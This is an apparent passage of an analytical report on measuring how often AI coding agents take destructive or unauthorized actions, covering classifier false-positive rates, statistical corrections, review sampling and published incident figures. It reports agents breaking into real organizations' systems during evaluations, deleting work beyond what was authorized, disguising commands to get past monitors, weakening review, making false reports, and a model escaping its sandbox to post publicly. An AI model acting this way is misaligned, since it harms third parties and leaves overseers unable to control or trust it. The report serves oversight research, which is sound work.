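The judge's written rules can also cause misses. Anthropic tested the auto mode classifier on the same three incidents, and it would have blocked 66% of the actions in one, 55% in another and 7% in the third. The third looked unusually like a normal hacking exercise, and the classifier's instructions exempt those from blocking.

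The model that argues against the flags sees only flagged traces, so it can remove errors from the count but can't add missed ones. It may also dismiss real errors for weak reasons, such as the user having approved something similar earlier.

Human reviewers also make mistakes at the last stage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Reviewers who have just read ten false alarms in a row may well expect the eleventh to be false too. An agent's reasoning can also mislead people. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) attributed the break-ins mainly to a faulty set-up, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In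 September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

### The auto mode classifier as a detector

Anthropic's March 2026 test of the auto mode classifier shows how often one detector is wrong about real agent actions. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. The model then reasons at length about anything the filter flagged.

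| Test set | What the figures show | Fast filter alone | Filter plus reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless actions flagged | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removed about 95% of the false alarms but lost about one in nine of the real overeager actions that the filter had caught.

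A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 30%.

That interval accounts only for sampling error, and the way Anthropic found the 52 actions probably makes the classifier look better than it is. Someone had refused or flagged all of them, so the set can't include harmful commands that an employee approved without reading closely and nobody noticed. The classifier may well miss a larger share of those, because they look more like normal work. Anthropic also used the set to tune the fast filter and to compare versions of the classifier that read different parts of the trace, so the classifier might miss a larger share of new cases.

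The artificial cases give a more precise miss rate, but it may not apply to real errors. The classifier missed 5.7% of the planted leaks, a third of its miss rate on the real actions. The artificial cases were all data leaks, and commands written to be dangerous may be easier to recognize than a well-meant clean-up that goes too far.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since March and published results from auto mode's wider use in August. The March figures still show how a detector's mistakes affect a count of rare errors.

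### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose 0.05% of actions are errors. A million actions then contain 500 errors and 999,500 harmless actions. The classifier catches 83% of the errors, or 415. It also flags 0.4% of the harmless actions, or 3,998. In total it flags 4,413 actions, about 0.44% of the million. Only 415 of those, about 9%, are errors.

The detector wrongly flags only one harmless action in 250, but there are about 2,000 harmless actions for every error, so it produces about eight false flags per error. Treating the share of actions flagged as the error rate would overstate that rate almost ninefold.

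The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common errors are. The same detector would be right in 68% of its flags if 1% of actions were errors, but in only 1% of them if 0.005% were. The share measured on a test set full of errors is therefore a poor guide to the share in ordinary logs.

False alarms also add up over a session. If they occur independently, a session of 40 tool calls has a 15% chance of at least one, and a session of 200 calls has a 55% chance. A company that assumed every flagged session contained an error would greatly overestimate its error rate.

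### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

If analysts know how often a detector is wrong, they can work backwards from the flagged share to the true rate. Flags come from real errors that the detector catches and from harmless actions that it wrongly flags:

Flagged share = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

Moving the terms that contain the true rate to one side gives

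Flagged share − false-positive rate = true rate × (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate).

Dividing by the last bracket gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

True rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate).

In the example, the numerator is 0.4413% − 0.4%, or 0.0413%, and the denominator is 1 − 0.17 − 0.004, or 0.826. Dividing the two gives 0.05%, the rate assumed at the start.

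The numerator is a small difference between two nearly equal numbers. If the false-positive rate is actually 0.45%, the numerator becomes −0.0087% and the estimated error rate is about −0.01%, which is impossible.

The March test flagged about 40 of 10,000 calls, a false-positive rate of 0.4% with a 95% interval of 0.29% to 0.54%, so it can't rule out a rate of 0.45%. The corrected error rate would be almost 0.2% at the lower end of that interval and negative at the upper end, so the same flagged share is consistent with anything from no errors to nearly four times the assumed error rate.

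The miss rate matters much less here, even though its estimate is very uncertain because it is based on 52 cases. The corrected error rate would be 0.045% with a miss rate of 8% and 0.059% with a miss rate of 30%.

Anthropic also does not say whether anyone checked that the 40 flagged calls among the 10,000 were harmless. If 0.05% of the 10,000 calls were errors too, about four of the flags were correct, and the false-positive rate was closer to 0.36%. Using that rate in the correction would double the estimated error rate to 0.1%.

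A larger test could measure the false-positive rate to within 0.02 percentage points, but it would need about 380,000 calls that people have confirmed as harmless. People checking that many calls would also find about 190 errors, so they could count those directly instead of using the correction.

Comparing models is easier, because the false-positive rate cancels out of the numerator when one model's flag rate is subtracted from the other's. Suppose the same detector flags 0.44% of one model's actions and 0.52% of another's. The difference between their true rates is 0.08 percentage points ÷ 0.826, or about 0.1 percentage points, whether the false-positive rate is 0.36% or 0.4%. This works only if the detector has the same error rates on both models. Anthropic likewise is most confident in comparisons of a model grader's output across conditions, and advises more caution about absolute rates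 from a single classifier.

### Human labels on flagged and unflagged traces

A better remedy is to use the flags only to decide what people read. Reviewers label a random sample of the flagged actions and another of the unflagged ones. They then weight each error by the number of actions that each action in its sample represents, so an error in a 1% sample counts 100 times.

This estimate doesn't use the detector's false-positive rate, because the reviewers check flagged actions directly. Suppose they read 500 of the 4,413 flagged actions and find 47 errors. Each action they read represents about 8.8 flagged actions, so the estimate is 415 errors among all the flagged actions, plus or minus about 110. Reading every flagged action would remove that uncertainty.

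The 85 errors that the detector missed are harder to count, since they are spread over more than 995,000 unflagged actions. But the detector's two steps give a clue about where to look. If the March figures hold, the million actions divide as follows:

| Group | Actions | Errors | Frequency of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the filter and confirmed by the reasoning step | 4,413 | 415 | 1 in 11 |
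| Flagged by the filter, then cleared | 81,012 | 52 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Never flagged | 914,575 | 33 | 1 in 28,000 |

The actions that the reasoning step cleared make up 8% of all actions but contain about 60% of the missed errors, so reviewers should sample them more heavily. If they read 10,000 of these actions, they would find about six errors, each of which would count as eight in the estimate of missed errors.

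Reading 10,000 of the never-flagged actions would most likely turn up no errors. By the rule of three, that result would still be consistent with about 270 errors in the group, eight times the true number. Most of the remaining uncertainty therefore comes from this group, even though it has the fewest errors, and only a much larger sample would reduce it.

Anthropic used a similar weighting to estimate how often Mythos 5, during training, did something reckless or dishonest and excused it because the website or app was simulated. It sampled episodes from certain families of tasks, had a model grade them, and weighted the results by the number of episodes in those families. The estimate was about 0.025% of all training episodes. The weighting corrects for which episodes were sampled, but not for the grading model's mistakes. A false-positive rate of 0.025% would produce that figure even if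 there were no real cases.

### Why recall is the hardest figure to know

Recall is the share of real errors that a search finds, or 1 minus the false-negative rate. Reviewers can tell how many flags are wrong just by reading them, but to measure recall they also need to know about the errors the search missed, and nobody has a list of those. Errors that people happened to notice, such as the 52 overeager actions, are probably easier to find than the rest.

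Comparing two separate searches can help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose user complaints reveal 40 errors and a classifier finds 50, with 20 found by both. The classifier found half of the errors that users complained about. If it also found half of the others, there were 100 errors in total. The two searches found 70 different errors, so both missed the other 30. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.

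This estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same conspicuous errors, which seems likely. Users complain about a deleted database, and a classifier can easily recognize one, but both searches may miss an unnecessary change to a settings file.

### Anthropic's searches in 2026

A search can also miss errors because it leaves out the transcripts that contain them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have reached the internet.

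The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In six runs, Claude had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time of its report, and neither had noticed the access, so a count based on complaints would have missed both.

In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found that the July search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. One of these runs contained a fourth incident, from January. The July search relied on AI agents, which apparently failed to find the transcripts of these runs rather than misreading them. Human review of the transcripts the search had cleared would not have revealed the fourth incident, because that run's transcript was not among them.

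The July search found three of the four incidents now known, a recall of 75%. With only four cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%, and it doesn't account for incidents nobody has found yet.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and subagents. A first pass kept the 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found all four incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

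Finding the four known incidents again is a useful check but doesn't prove that the scan would find nearly all such cases. A scan that catches only 47% of such cases would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic also designed this scan after studying the incidents, so the scan may be better at finding similar cases than different ones.

The first pass discarded about 472 million transcripts, too many to check by sampling. Even if people read 10,000 of them at random and found no incidents, by the rule of three there could still be up to about 140,000 among the rest. A better reason to trust the filter is that a model can hardly attack an outside system without an address appearing somewhere in the transcript. But some programs connect to a default server without displaying its address, so the filter could have missed a few cases.

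The scan's result also applies only to serious incidents. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described other unintended actions, which the company considered much less severe. In one type, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

The two searches found incidents at very different rates, with six in 141,006 runs (1 in 23,500) and seven in 481 million transcripts (1 in 69 million). Much of the 481 million came from work in which a break-in was far less likely, and the count includes subagent logs, which are only parts of sessions.

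Both figures come from logs of Anthropic's own evaluations, training and internal work, so neither is an error rate for customers. In all four incidents, Claude had instructions to break into a target and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but measuring how often it happens there would require searching customers' logs.

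## Rejections, interruptions and reverts as early signs of error

Searching logs is slow, but users catch some errors themselves. When they refuse a command, interrupt an agent or undo its work, the product or the code's history usually records it, so a company can easily count these actions. The counts are hard to interpret because people also do these things when the agent has made no mistake, and they miss many of the mistakes it does make.

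| Correction | When it appears | What it can catch | Harmless events that look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an action | Before the action | Commands that look dangerous | The user would rather run the command personally |
| Interrupting | Seconds to minutes into a turn | An agent visibly going the wrong way | The agent is slow, or the user already has enough help |
| Objecting in words | Usually the next message | Broken code, false reports, unrequested changes | The user has changed their mind |
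| Discarding a change | Before the user saves it to the project | Code that the user read or tried and disliked | Drafts, experiments, temporary test code |
| Rejecting a pull request | Often within hours | Failing tests, wrong or incomplete fixes | Someone else has already solved the problem |
| Reverting or fixing after merging | Days to weeks | Bugs that show up in use | A planned rollback, or new priorities |
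| Restoring from backup | When someone notices the loss | Deleted or corrupted data | Recovery drills, disk failures, human mistakes |

Early corrections are common and often trivial. A restore is much stronger evidence of a serious error, but it comes only after the damage. Some errors happen too fast to be corrected early. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so the founder could react only afterwards.

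### Objections and interruptions

SWE-chat records several of these corrections. Its data come from developers who install Entire.io, an open-source tool that links agent sessions to the resulting code, and publish their logs. By September 2026, the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls. That is more than three times as many sessions as the first release in April. Baumann and colleagues describe these users as early adopters, so the users' habits may not be typical.

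In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work in 45.7%, and they did one or the other in 50.2%. This doesn't mean that half of all requests go badly, because the definition of an objection is very broad. It covers reports that something is broken and demands to undo a change, but also users who change the requirements halfway through, for example by deciding to skip the tests. The judge is also instructed to lean towards an objection when it is unsure and the message contains words such as "wrong" or "never mind".

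The judge is a small model that Baumann and colleagues chose partly for its low cost. Its labels for whether a message was an objection matched people's in 79 of 100 test cases. If it is wrong equally often across the whole dataset, the true share of objections could be anywhere from about 25%, if every mistake is a false alarm, to about 67%, if every mistake is a miss.

Objections also depend on what users can see. In SWE-chat, 74% of the prompts in one group about visual interfaces were objections. Users can easily spot a misplaced button but may not notice a missing database record for months.

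Users also interrupt agents for various reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users had enough help to continue alone in 7%, wanted to take the next step themselves in another 7%, and changed the requirements in 5%. Few of these reasons clearly indicate a consequential error.

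Many interruptions also come before the agent has changed anything. In SWE-chat, the agent's last tool call before 14.7% of interruptions was the one that exits planning mode, though this call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. The users had apparently seen the plan and wanted something else.

The interruption rate can rise as people gain experience with an agent. Anthropic found that users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. The share of sessions in which users let the agent run without any manual approval also rose, from about 20% among newer users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. The agent probably doesn't make almost twice as many errors for experienced users. A more likely explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when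 they don't like what they see. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks. Comparisons of interruption rates should therefore match users by experience and permission settings.

### Why discarded code is not an error count

Baumann and colleagues also traced each line of code that agents wrote. In the September release, 59.4% of the lines survived into the code that users committed, up from 44.3% in April. Better agents may explain part of the increase, but the dataset had also grown from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions had fallen from 85% to 69%.

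Users deleted about 30% of all the code the agents wrote, and these deletions made up most of the lost code. The agents rewrote much of the rest. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found that in 92 cases the code had not reappeared in any form, so users really were throwing it away. But the deleted code may have worked perfectly, since a developer might ask for two versions of a page and keep one, or have the agent write a temporary script to track down a bug.

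Code that survives can still be flawed. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of the agent's lines survived, compared with 55.9% in sessions where people and agents wrote the code together. But an automated scanner found about three times as many new security problems per line in the sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code. Users who leave all the coding to an agent may read less of what it writes.

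Code survival also misses errors outside the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) makes this point about actions such as running commands or installing software, whose effects may never appear in the finished code. For example, an agent could wipe a live database even if every line it wrote in that session survived.

### What a low refusal rate can mean

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. The company suspects that many people approve commands by reflex. The two figures don't prove this, because most commands are routine, while a plan contains many more things to disagree with. To find out whether people are paying attention, researchers need to test them with prompts known to be dangerous.

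Anthropic ran such a test and published the results in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. Both the tester and the classifier allowed the remaining 110.

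Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible reason, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, so some of the drop could reflect which testers remained.

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The setting was also artificial. The testers may have been careless because the code a command could destroy wasn't theirs, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may also have made them more careful than usual. The 89% covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In the March test on real overeager actions, the classifier had missed 17%. Anthropic's comparison of real flagged sessions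 also favoured auto mode, but the experiment is better evidence about people's attention than about how the classifier performs in ordinary use.

Even if real users are several times more attentive than the testers, the refusal rate is a very weak indicator of how often agents propose dangerous commands. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users refuse 13.6% of those, refusals of dangerous commands make up 0.0136% of all prompts. With a total refusal rate of 3%, only about one refusal in 220 stops a dangerous command. If the agent began to propose dangerous commands twice as often, the refusal rate would rise only to about 3.01%, a change too small to notice.

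Many actions never prompt the user for approval, so the user has no chance to refuse them, even when the agent behaves badly. As of June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. About 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands at least once. Automatic approval contributed to the harm in 80 of the 290 reports of file damage and leaks that Zhong and colleagues studied.

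A low refusal rate can mean that the agent rarely proposes anything harmful, that users have stopped reading the permission prompts, that the prompts don't show what a command will do, or that users have turned them off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against treating repeated approval as trust, since users may approve out of habit or under pressure to deliver. A company could distinguish between these explanations by planting harmless test prompts, as Anthropic did, and by reading a random sample of the actions that users approved.

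### Rejected pull requests

A pull request gives people another chance to stop an error before it reaches the main code. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents on GitHub. Maintainers had merged 71.5% and closed 21.6% without merging, and the other 6.9% were still open. The median time to a decision was under an hour for OpenAI's Codex, nine hours for Cognition's Devin and 13 hours for GitHub Copilot.

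*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of 600 rejected pull requests. No person had meaningfully reviewed 38% of them before they were closed, and 23% duplicated other work. Failed builds or tests accounted for 17%, and technically incorrect code for only 3%. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) looked only at bug fixes, where mistakes were more common. Of 326 rejected fixes, 18.1% failed tests and 15.3% were incorrect or incomplete, but the most common reason for rejection, at 22.1%, was that another pull request had already solved the problem.

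Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, left out pull requests that only bots had reviewed. Even so, only 35.7% of the 353 rejections they read showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% had to do with the project's workflow, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

The reasons for rejection can change a comparison between agents. In the data that Peralta and colleagues used, maintainers rejected 46% of Devin's pull requests and 29% of Codex's, but the agents' estimated failure rates are much closer. Only 24% of Devin's rejections in the sample were clear failures, compared with 48% of Codex's. Multiplying these shares by the rejection rates gives clear failures in about 11% of Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's. If every rejection without a visible reason was also a failure, the figures would be about 25% and 24%.

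Merge rates also depend on which projects agents work in. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers pull requests for code that sets up servers and cloud services. Maintainers merged 87.4% of requests from agents whose involvement was not disclosed, compared with 78.9% of requests from people. Within the same repositories, and after adjusting for size, tool and month, the undisclosed agents' merge rate was 4 percentage points lower than people's. Their overall rate was apparently higher because they worked more often in projects that merge almost everything.

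A merge doesn't show that a person checked the code. Among agents' pull requests with a recorded review, 57.6% had reviews only from other agents, according to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), although a maintainer may read a change without leaving a comment. A bug that a reviewer catches before merging has usually harmed nobody, so a rejected pull request is at most a near miss.

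### Reverts and fixes after merging

Reverts come closer to measuring consequential errors, because they undo changes that had already become part of the project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI, and analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, but the share that were reverts fell slightly.

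After adjusting for differences between developers, He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so reverts became less common per change. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, as they conclude, but it doesn't show that errors became rarer. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, so developers may have been repairing faulty changes instead of reverting them. The researchers could not tell how many of the fixes were for older bugs, and they found no sign that developers opened fixes unusually often after merging AI-written code.

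People were also checking less. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Revert figures miss bugs that nobody notices. They also count pull requests that undo earlier changes without identifying those changes. AI-labelled pull requests were less likely to be reverts, but this shows only that people seldom labelled reverts as AI-written, not how often they reverted AI-written code.

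*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) linked later fixes to the changes that made them necessary. Of 4,505 agent pull requests, 22.9% were followed by a fix to the same file within 30 days of merging. People and a language model then checked whether each fix repaired something the pull request had introduced. Only 4.5% of the pull requests had such a fix, so the simple count was about five times too high. In repositories with changes from both agents and people, the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The search would miss repairs made in a different file, and most of the bugs it found were probably far less serious than a lost database.

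Other researchers measure how long merged code lasts before someone changes it. *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that, at any given time, a line from an agent was 17% less likely to be modified than a line from a person when each pull request was weighted equally. But a file's size and recent activity predicted changes better than the code itself did. Even a correct line will soon change in a busy file, while a faulty line may last for years in a file that is rarely edited.

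The result can also depend on the statistical method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code when the researchers treated every line as independent. When they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together, only three analyses showed this, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. For agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly Copilot, the choice of method changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction.

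### How to validate an indicator

A company should show that each type of correction predicts severe errors before using it as a warning sign. It must identify those errors from a separate source, such as database audit logs, backup restores or a random sample of sessions. If investigators look for severe errors only in sessions with a revert, they will miss any in other sessions and can't tell whether reverts predict them.

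Suppose that 2% of a million sessions lead to a revert within a week. Over the next three months, investigators trace severe errors to 1 in 2,000 of those sessions and to 1 in 20,000 of the others. Sessions with a revert are then ten times as likely to have a severe error, so it makes sense to read them first. But they account for only 10 of the 59 severe errors. Anyone who counted each revert as a severe error would miss the other 49, or 83% of the total, and include 19,990 sessions without one.

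Plausible early signs of error may not predict which pull requests will need fixes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared four signals available at the time of merging and found almost no difference between pull requests that later needed a fix and those that didn't. Within repositories, only the number of commits was clearly related to later fixes. A pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a verified fix.

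The company also needs to know how long after a merge fixes tend to arrive. In the same study, half of the fixes that arrived within 30 days came in the first week. A chart comparing last week's merges with last month's would therefore show the rate of fixes falling by about half, even if nothing had improved. The researchers avoided this by dropping every pull request they could not follow for the full 30 days, including 67 of the 130 from Claude Code.

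An indicator must also keep predicting errors when the product changes. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in auto mode, where a classifier replaces most permission prompts, so refusal rates before and after that date cover different sets of actions. To check this, a company could randomly assign some users to the old interface and test whether the indicator predicts severe errors equally well in both groups. It should repeat the test if managers start to use the indicator as a target, since developers who want a low revert rate can fix a faulty change with a new one instead of reverting it.

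## Measured rates of destructive and unauthorized actions by coding agents

Researchers have used developers' objections to count damage by agents in thousands of real coding sessions, though objections don't capture every error. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published figures from their own monitoring. The rates range from several percent of sessions to fewer than two in a million model responses, partly because each measurement counts something different.

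### Damage that developers objected to

Tang and colleagues, most of them at the University of Notre Dame, took their 20,574 sessions from two public sources. Developers had saved 14,789 of them with SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and put the files in public repositories. These sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026. The other 5,785 came from SWE-chat.

Of the 16,118 episodes in which developers objected, 1,372 involved damage to code or systems, or 6.7 per 100 sessions. A quick revert could undo the damage in all but 11. Those 11 amount to about 5 per 10,000 sessions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 10.

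In most of the 11 cases, an agent went beyond what the developer had authorized. One agent finalized a software release without confirmation. Another rewrote a project's Git history and deleted uncommitted work, and a third downgraded core packages in an environment for training a model.

Milder cases of overstepping were much more common. About 8 times per 100 sessions, the agent did more than the developer had asked. For example, when one developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, the agent changed the shape of the whole presentation, although the developer wanted landscape throughout. About 30 times per 100 sessions, the agent broke an explicit instruction, and some episodes fell into both categories. Some of the broken instructions involved unauthorized actions, such as turning a small database change into a full migration, but others were only annoying, such as asking for confirmation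 after the developer had said not to. Adding the two categories together would therefore greatly overstate the rate of unauthorized actions.

### Why 5 per 10,000 may be wrong

The count leaves out damage that the developer repaired without comment or discovered after the session. It also leaves out about 147 episodes in which the developer objected but the conversation didn't show whether there was damage. If one in ten of those episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, the total would rise from 11 to about 26, or 13 per 10,000 sessions.

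Some evidence may also never have reached the judge, because the software cut the middle out of long agent turns to fit long sessions into the model. It kept 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions and as few as 500 in very long ones. It left the developers' messages complete, so a complaint about a deleted folder would remain even if the command that deleted it was cut. When the researchers reran 30 sessions without cuts, the two lists of episodes overlapped by 82%.

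Two people checked 200 episodes and judged 93% of them genuine, and checks of 30 sessions suggested that the search had found most of the visible episodes. But nearly all of those episodes involved only lost time or trust, so the checks provide little evidence about the 11 severe cases. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, found 362 episodes in 500 of the sessions and graded fewer than 2% as hard to reverse. That is between zero and seven episodes, or at most 140 per 10,000 sessions.

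The figure could also be too high. Some developers who wrote that their data was gone may have found a backup later, and the conversation would not show it.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used judge models, rather than user objections, to find cases where agents weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission. It found severe cases in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions (190 per 10,000), about 36 times the rate of hard-to-reverse damage in the Notre Dame data. The two figures are compatible because an agent can switch off a check without breaking anything, and the developer may never notice.

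The true rate in these sessions may differ from the rate for other users. Developers chose to make the logs public, so private company projects are largely missing. Many of the sessions also used older agents that have since been replaced by more capable ones.

### Editors, command lines and the trend over time

Agents in code editors and agents on the command line damaged different things. The table shows Tang and colleagues' percentages converted to episodes per 10,000 sessions.

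| Where the damage occurred | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Code the agent was working on | 641 | 307 |
| Rest of the project | 97 | 162 |
| Machine's settings and software | 16 | 12 |
| Outside systems | 12 | 41 |
| All damage | 766 | 521 |
| Hard-to-reverse damage, anywhere | 4 | 7 |

Command-line agents did less damage overall than agents in editors, but more than three times as much to outside systems, such as live websites and cloud services. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because developers use command-line agents for a wider range of work, including deployment and version control. The sessions are also longer, so there is more time for something to go wrong. Because the developers, agents and tasks differed too, moving the same job from an editor to the command line would not necessarily make it riskier.

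The last row is based on only five episodes in editors and six on the command line. Its confidence intervals run from about 1 to 10 per 10,000 sessions for editors and from 3 to 16 for the command line, so the difference could easily be chance.

Episodes of all kinds became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026. The rate per user turn fell by about 0.00026 a day, or 0.12 over the period, which is large compared with the whole-dataset averages of 0.132 in editors and 0.051 on the command line. However, command-line sessions became more common over the same period. A complete switch from editors to the command line would by itself have lowered the rate by 0.08, so better agents may account for only part of the fall.

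Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested extra work also made up a smaller share of episodes over time, while violations of instructions and false reports made up a larger share. The changes were in the same direction in both settings, though some were too small to distinguish from chance.

The share of episodes with a broken instruction can rise even as agents break instructions less often. If episodes fell from 0.13 to 0.05 per turn while that share rose from 30% to 45%, broken instructions would still fall from 0.039 to about 0.023 per turn. The 11 episodes of severe damage in 20 months are too few to show a trend.

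### Severe harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has compared real Claude Code sessions in which users approved actions themselves with sessions in auto mode, where a classifier decides whether to approve them. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and come from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged all of them for review. A model then graded each session on Anthropic's scales for harm and for how explicit the request was.

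In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, the model found severe harm (7 or higher) that the user had not explicitly asked for.

Neither percentage is an error rate for Claude Code, because the denominator contains only suspicious sessions. To get a rate for all sessions, one would need

Severe harm per session = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with severe harm + severe harm in unflagged sessions.

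Anthropic published only the share of flagged sessions that were severe. If the pipeline flags 1 session in 1,000, the flagged sessions contribute 0.6 severe cases per 10,000 sessions under manual approval and 0.2 in auto mode. If it flags 1 in 100, they contribute 6 under manual approval and 2 in auto mode. The severe cases it misses would add to these figures.

The comparison between the two modes also depends on how often the pipeline flags sessions in each. If it flags auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode has more flagged harm per session despite the lower percentage.

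This could happen if blocked commands lead to flags. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included at least one block. Sessions where the classifier stopped a database deletion belong in the comparison, since auto mode is meant to prevent harm. But if the classifier also blocks harmless commands and those sessions are flagged, the percentage of flagged sessions with severe harm falls even though no one is safer. Anthropic doesn't say whether blocks contribute to flags.

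Users also chose their own mode, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. If developers follow that advice, the sessions most likely to destroy a production database will be in the manual group, and manual approval will look worse than it is. But auto mode is popular for long unattended jobs, which give an agent more chances to do damage, and this could make auto mode look worse than it is. A fair test would assign users to a mode at random.

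Anthropic gives no session counts, so it is harder to tell whether the difference is due to chance. With 1,000 flagged sessions in each group, the results would be 63 and 24, a clear difference. With 100 in each, they would be about 6 and 2, which could easily be luck. The result is decent evidence that auto mode is not much worse than manual approval, but it doesn't establish how often either fails.

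### What OpenAI's monitoring found

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its employees use. In March 2026, the company reported that its monitor had raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of traces, and that employees deliberately testing the system had set off many of the alerts.

The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agents saw and did, including their reasoning. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. The behavior it caught included agents disguising commands to get past a monitor and trying to upload files to the public internet.

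A thousand alerts would be a rate of 1 per 10,000 in 10 million traces, or about 0.1 per 10,000 in 90 million. Excluding the deliberate tests would lower the rate, while counting undetected cases would raise it by an unknown amount. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, but people mostly report what is easy to notice.

Low rates on existing models may not carry over to new ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the evaluation's public instructions said to submit them on GitHub. To follow the public instructions, the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (an isolated environment meant to prevent outside access) and then opened a public pull request.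 OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other participants had already seen the technique and used it in their own submissions.

Earlier models had given up at the same barrier. OpenAI paused access to the new model, added a monitor that reviews the whole trace and can stop a session, then restored limited access. It reports no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since. Without the number of sessions in those weeks, the rule of three can't give an upper limit on the rate.

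OpenAI also replayed some of the model's earlier failures with the new safeguards in place, and judged every action the safeguards missed to be low-severity. One was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill, which timed out before it could run. The low rating is fair for the harm that occurred, but the command might have stopped a great deal of work if it had run.

### Rates in Anthropic's system cards

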